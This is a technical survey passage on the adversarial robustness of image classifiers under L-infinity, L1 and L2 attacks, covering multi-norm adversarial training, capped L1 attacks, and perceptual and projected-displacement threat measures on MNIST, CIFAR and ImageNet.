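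Combining both kinds of feature brings no real gain, because the theorem shows that every classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. The L-infinity attacker can shift each weak feature of an input labelled +1 by 0.04, so that the weak features look exactly like those of an input labelled −1, while the strong feature still points to +1. The L1 attacker can start with an input labelled −1 and flip its strong feature to +1, while the weak features still point to −1. The two altered inputs look the same but have opposite labels, so no classifier can label both correctly.

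These two altered inputs follow the same probability distribution, so a classifier cannot determine the original label from them, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument applies with the labels swapped, so the average accuracy under the two attacks is at most 50%, which a classifier that always answers +1 would also achieve. Union accuracy cannot exceed that average, so it is also at most 50%.

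Tramèr and Boneh call L-infinity and L1 changes "mutually exclusive" in this task. They acknowledge that the task is much simpler than real data. It also differs from image recognition because nobody could recover the original label from the altered input, however well they understood the task, whereas a person can usually still read an attacked digit. The theorem therefore shows that robustness in two norms can conflict, but not that it must on MNIST.

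A second theorem covers small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. A classifier that relies on the strong feature may then fail to find it, while one that ignores it is vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. The average error rate under the two attacks is at least one half minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Adding more norms to a threat model would not remove this conflict, since shifts are large in all of them.

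### Training against three norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several norms to find out how serious the conflict is on real images. At each step they attacked every training image once in each norm. Their "max" strategy trained the network only on the altered version with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trained it on all the altered versions.

EAD, an L1 attack, was too slow to run at every training step. PGD is faster, but its steepest step in L1 changes only the one pixel with the largest gradient, so it would need many steps to alter a useful number of pixels. A new attack called SLIDE instead changes a set fraction of the pixels at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients. It found adversarial examples about as well as EAD.

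They trained MNIST networks of the Madry model's architecture with budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images under the strongest combination of attacks in each norm:

| Trained against | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
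| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| All three, avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

Training against all three norms raised union accuracy from 6.8% to about 50%. If robustness in one norm did not reduce robustness in the others, a single network could match the best figure in each column and reach a union accuracy of up to 71.8%.

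Gradient masking explains part of the shortfall. Both multi-norm networks learned to threshold pixels, as the Madry model did. The max network kept 75.7% accuracy under L2 PGD but only 59.7% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack. Training could not correct this because it used only gradient-based attacks.

The networks trained against L2 or L1 alone did not learn these thresholds, even though doing so would have reduced their training loss. The L-infinity network kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD, while the L2 network, which was trained against that attack, kept 74.7%. The L2 network was nevertheless far more robust when Tramèr and Boneh used other L2 attacks, so a network can do worse on its training objective and still be more robust.

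The trade-off between robustness in different norms was smaller on CIFAR10, where simple thresholds are of little use. With budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 2000/255 in L1, the max network had a union accuracy of 61.1%, about 5 points below the 66.2% possible with no trade-off.

A union also leaves out mixtures of its members. An attacker might use half the L-infinity budget on every pixel and half the L1 budget on a few of them. The combined change can exceed both limits even though each part is within its own. On CIFAR10, such mixtures reduced the max network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more. Networks trained against both fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A defence that withstands each kind of change separately can therefore still fail against a smaller amount of both together.

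### Choosing the norm at every step

Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter argued that the max and avg strategies train against attacks that are too narrow. Each attack searches its own ball from start to finish and cannot use what the others find. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, they replaced the separate attacks with one, called multi steepest descent:

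$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_p\!\left(\delta^{(t)} + v_p\right) \ \text{for each norm } p, \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L\!\left(f(x + \delta_p^{(t+1)}),\, y\right)$$

At each iteration, the program tries the steepest step $v_p$ in each norm from the current change $\delta^{(t)}$. The projection $\Pi_p$ brings each result back inside the ball for that norm. The program keeps the result with the highest loss and starts the next iteration from there, so a search might begin by changing every pixel slightly and later concentrate on a few.

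The MNIST budgets were the same as Tramèr and Boneh's. For CIFAR10, Maini and colleagues used 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. They retrained networks with the max and avg strategies for comparison:

| Training | MNIST, union | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR10, union | CIFAR10, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 3.7% | 90.3% | 15.6% | 50.7% |
| All three, avg | 34.9% | 65.2% | 40.6% | 42.5% |
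| All three, max | 42.1% | 51.0% | 34.9% | 44.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 62.7% | 47.0% | 48.0% |

Multi steepest descent had the best union accuracy on both datasets. It was also easier to use. In a quick test on MNIST, about 40% of the training settings that Maini's group tried for it gave a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the settings for the max strategy gave a union accuracy above 40%. The network trained with multi steepest descent had fewer threshold filters than the max and avg networks and resisted gradient-free attacks better.

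The size of the improvement on MNIST is uncertain. The max strategy reached 52.4% in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment but only 42.1% here, where the networks came from a different training run and the attacks included ten random restarts. Compared with the higher figure, multi steepest descent gains 6 points instead of 16.

In the L-infinity columns, the broader protection of multi steepest descent lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on CIFAR10 but by almost 28 points on MNIST. A network built to follow Sharma and Chen's advice would therefore have done badly in the original contest. Some of the MNIST loss may be harmless, because a model that always classified images as people do might score no more than 74% at this L-infinity limit. But the 58.4% accuracy of multi steepest descent is still well below that.

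### Multi-norm results since 2024

Later methods have raised union accuracy gradually, mostly on colour images. *RAMP* (2024) reported 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, and described these as the best results at the time. Its best figures come from larger networks, so the improvement over multi steepest descent's 47.0% is not due to the training method alone.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports higher union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity than multi steepest descent: 18.23% against 15.21% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 39.65% against 35.84% on ImageNet-100. Even with the newer defence, the model misclassifies more than four in five CIFAR-100 images when an attacker may choose among the three norms, including those it gets wrong without an attack.

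*S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. Both allow 12 in L1, but one allows 2/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, while the other allows 8/255 in L-infinity and 1.5 in L2. Researchers have to agree on three budgets for a three-norm benchmark instead of one, and changing any of them can change which defence looks best.

Papers use the word "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy. A model with 50% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 70% under L2 attacks would score 60% by that definition, but its accuracy against an attacker who can choose either norm is at most 50%.

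### Limiting the peak of an L1 attack

EAD's examples had a small L1 distortion and a very large L-infinity distortion, which could suggest that L1 attacks need large peaks to succeed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by putting a ceiling on each colour value's change while keeping the L1 budget. The attacker may use any change in the intersection

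$$\mathcal{S}(B, c; x) = \{\, \delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le B,\ \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le c,\ \ x + \delta \in [0,1]^D \,\}$$

where $B$ is the L1 budget, $c$ is the cap and $D$ is the number of colour values in the image. With $c = 1$, the cap has no effect.

After each step of an attack, the program projects the change back into this set. It shrinks every entry towards zero by the same amount, then clips any entry that still exceeds the cap. It uses the smallest shrinkage that brings the total within budget. For example, suppose an attack proposes changes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with a cap of 0.2 and a budget of 0.4. Shrinking each by 0.05 gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05, and clipping the first to 0.2 brings the total to 0.4. EAD uses a similar shrinkage step, but its only limit on each entry is the full pixel range.

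Shirian and colleagues ran three L1 attacks, including SLIDE, on six undefended networks, for a total of 18 settings. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the main L1 budgets were 4 for the two CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet. In each setting, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate.

A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 settings, and in some the cap could be as low as 2/255. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. The median peak change fell by 80%, and the changes spread over nearly three times as many colour values, by the estimate used above for EAD. The 97% is partly a result of the group selecting caps that kept at least 95%, so the informative result is how tight those caps could be.

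Attacks on undefended networks therefore do not need large peaks, even under an L1 limit. Minimising L1 favours concentrated changes, but an attacker who has to spread the change out can usually still succeed within the same L1 total. To check that the capped attacks were not just making smaller changes, the group also compared capped and uncapped examples with almost equal L1 distortion. On CIFAR-10, the median peak for one attack was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it.

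The attacker has to search within the cap from the start. When the group ran an ordinary L1 attack on CIFAR-10 and clipped the finished changes to 16/255, the attack succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with about 92% when it stayed within the cap throughout. For another attack, the figures were 3.8% and 92%. Clipping an EAD example to 0.3 for the MNIST challenge would cause the same problem.

In some settings, the capped attack succeeded more often than the uncapped one. On one ImageNet network, success rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Any change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples that were available to it. The share of success that the capped attack "kept" is therefore too high in these cases. Repeating the attack five times on another network reduced a similar gap from 4 points to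 2.

Results varied more for networks with adversarial training. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 changes, one attack kept 96.6% of its success with a cap of 32/255. A network trained with multi steepest descent required a looser cap of 64/255. Networks trained against L-infinity were the exception most relevant to Sharma and Chen's argument. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the stronger of two attacks could not keep 95% of its success under any cap tested, even 64/255. SLIDE kept 95% of its success on ImageNet with a cap of 4/255, but it succeeded on only 6% of the images without a cap.

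We would expect this if L-infinity training makes a network resist small changes everywhere but leaves it exposed to large changes in a few places. The study covers colour photographs and attackers who know the network's weights, so it does not directly test whether EAD examples transfer between MNIST networks.

L1 attacks can fool undefended networks without large changes to any single pixel, but they appear to need such changes against the Madry model. An L1 attack capped at 0.3 per pixel stays inside the contest's box, where the strongest known attack leaves the model with 88.00% accuracy. Without that cap, EAD at $\kappa = 30$ fooled the model on 94.5% of images. Unless someone finds a far stronger attack inside the box, an L1 attack must change some pixels by more than 0.3 to do nearly as well.

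### Distances measured inside a neural network

Norms compare images pixel by pixel, but a neural network trained on photographs responds to edges, textures and shapes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed limiting an attacker by how much a change alters these responses. They used a distance called LPIPS. The program feeds both images through a trained network and compares the outputs of its internal units, called activations, at several layers. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, scaled so that no layer dominates, the distance is

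$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

and the attacker may use any image whose distance from the original is at most $\varepsilon$. The formula still contains an L2 norm, but it applies to the activations instead of the pixels. The same change to a few pixels can therefore receive a different score depending on where it is and what surrounds it.

Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that this set closely approximates all changes that fool a model and people cannot see. They also developed attacks within the set, trained networks against them, and reported that the defence generalised to kinds of attack not used in training. That would be a considerable advantage over union training, which requires designers to list every norm in advance.

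The main weakness is that the distance comes from a neural network, which an attacker can fool too. An attacker might find a change that people see easily but that hardly affects the activations, so the threat model would permit it. An invisible change can also produce a large distance. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) state that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to adversarial attacks and cite several examples. Other researchers have designed distances to resist such attacks, including one with a provable guarantee.

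A learned distance is also harder to use in an attack. The set of images within a given LPIPS distance has an irregular shape, unlike an L-infinity box, so programs can only approximate projection onto it. When an attack fails, it may be unclear whether the model is robust or the search was poor. These distances depend on what their networks learned. Shirian's group found that capping one L1 attack on ImageNet reduced median LPIPS distance by about 68%, but did not take this as proof that people would find the changes harder to see.

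### Weighing a change by its direction

Muthukumar and colleagues dropped the aim of measuring visibility and asked instead how far a change moves an image towards another class. Their measure, projected displacement, uses a stored collection of training images. For an image $x$ and each stored image $\tilde{x}$ from a different class, the program finds the straight-line direction $u$ from one to the other. The threat of a change $\delta$ is

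$$d_{\text{PD}}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \ \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle,\, 0)}{\beta\, \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

The term $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is how far the change moves $x$ along the line towards $\tilde{x}$. Muthukumar's group set $\beta$ to one half, so a change that goes halfway to an image of another class has a threat of at least 1.

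Moving the 7 in Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits halfway towards the 9 takes an L2 distortion of only 1.6 but has a threat of 1 in that direction. Random noise with an L2 distortion of 8.4 is over five times larger, but it typically moves the image by only about 0.3 along any one direction, for a threat of roughly 0.2. The full score would be somewhat higher because it takes the largest value over all the stored images. Reversing the sign of a change leaves every norm the same but can turn a movement towards another class into a movement away from it.

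The ideal version of the measure divides by the exact distance along each line at which the true label changes. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier would then be robust to every change with a threat of up to 1, so robustness would never require a wrong answer. No $p$-norm with a single budget can guarantee this in general. But computing the ideal version requires knowing the true label of every image along those lines, which would amount to already having a perfect classifier.

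The practical version replaces this knowledge with stored images and the guess that labels change about halfway between them. This guess can be badly wrong. Moving every pixel 30% of the way towards an image of another digit has a threat of only 0.6 in that direction. Jacobsen's automatic attack on MNIST makes roughly this kind of change, and people see a new digit in about a fifth of the resulting images. A limit of 1 could therefore allow many images that no longer show the original digit.

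Muthukumar's group tested the measure on ImageNet with 50 stored images per class. They corrupted 5,000 photographs in 30 ways, such as blur, noise, compression and fog, at five strengths each, and treated these as safe changes that preserve the label. For unsafe changes, they used the differences between photographs from different classes.

Many corruptions were as large in L-infinity as the unsafe changes, so any L-infinity limit that excluded the unsafe changes also excluded many blurred or noisy photographs that people could still recognise. Projected displacement separated most safe changes from unsafe ones. DreamSim, a neural distance adjusted to match human similarity judgements, did too, but it needs a large trained network and a collection of those judgements.

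The test favours projected displacement to some extent. The unsafe changes in the test follow a straight line from one photograph to another of a different class, which is the kind of movement the measure is designed to detect. An attacker could change what a photograph shows without following such a line, for instance by painting a small object over the original one. The group relied on its own inspection of the corrupted photographs and did not run a study with human viewers.

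The measure can also account for where a change is. In one variant, the program counts only the pixels that belong to the main object. For one photograph, switching from the basic measure to this variant lowered the threat of a corruption confined to the background from 1.4 to 0, and raised the threat of a corruption of the object itself from 0.68 to 1.78. The variant would suit an attacker who only has to keep the object recognisable, provided the program identifies the object correctly.

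Finally, the group tested six defended ImageNet networks against changes that had to stay within both a projected displacement limit and an L-infinity limit. Every network scored higher than under L-infinity alone, and the best rose from 25% to 32%. XCiT-L12 rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking a network that had scored 5%. Some increase is inevitable, because fewer changes satisfy both limits. By the group's definition of the test, both limits were 16/255, which allows a change to move an image only about 3% of the way towards any stored image.

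The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because the group first ran a standard L-infinity attack and only then projected the finished changes into the smaller set. Shirian's experiments with clipping show how much success an attacker can lose by applying a limit only at the end. An attack that enforced both limits throughout might reduce these accuracies considerably and could change the ranking of the networks again.
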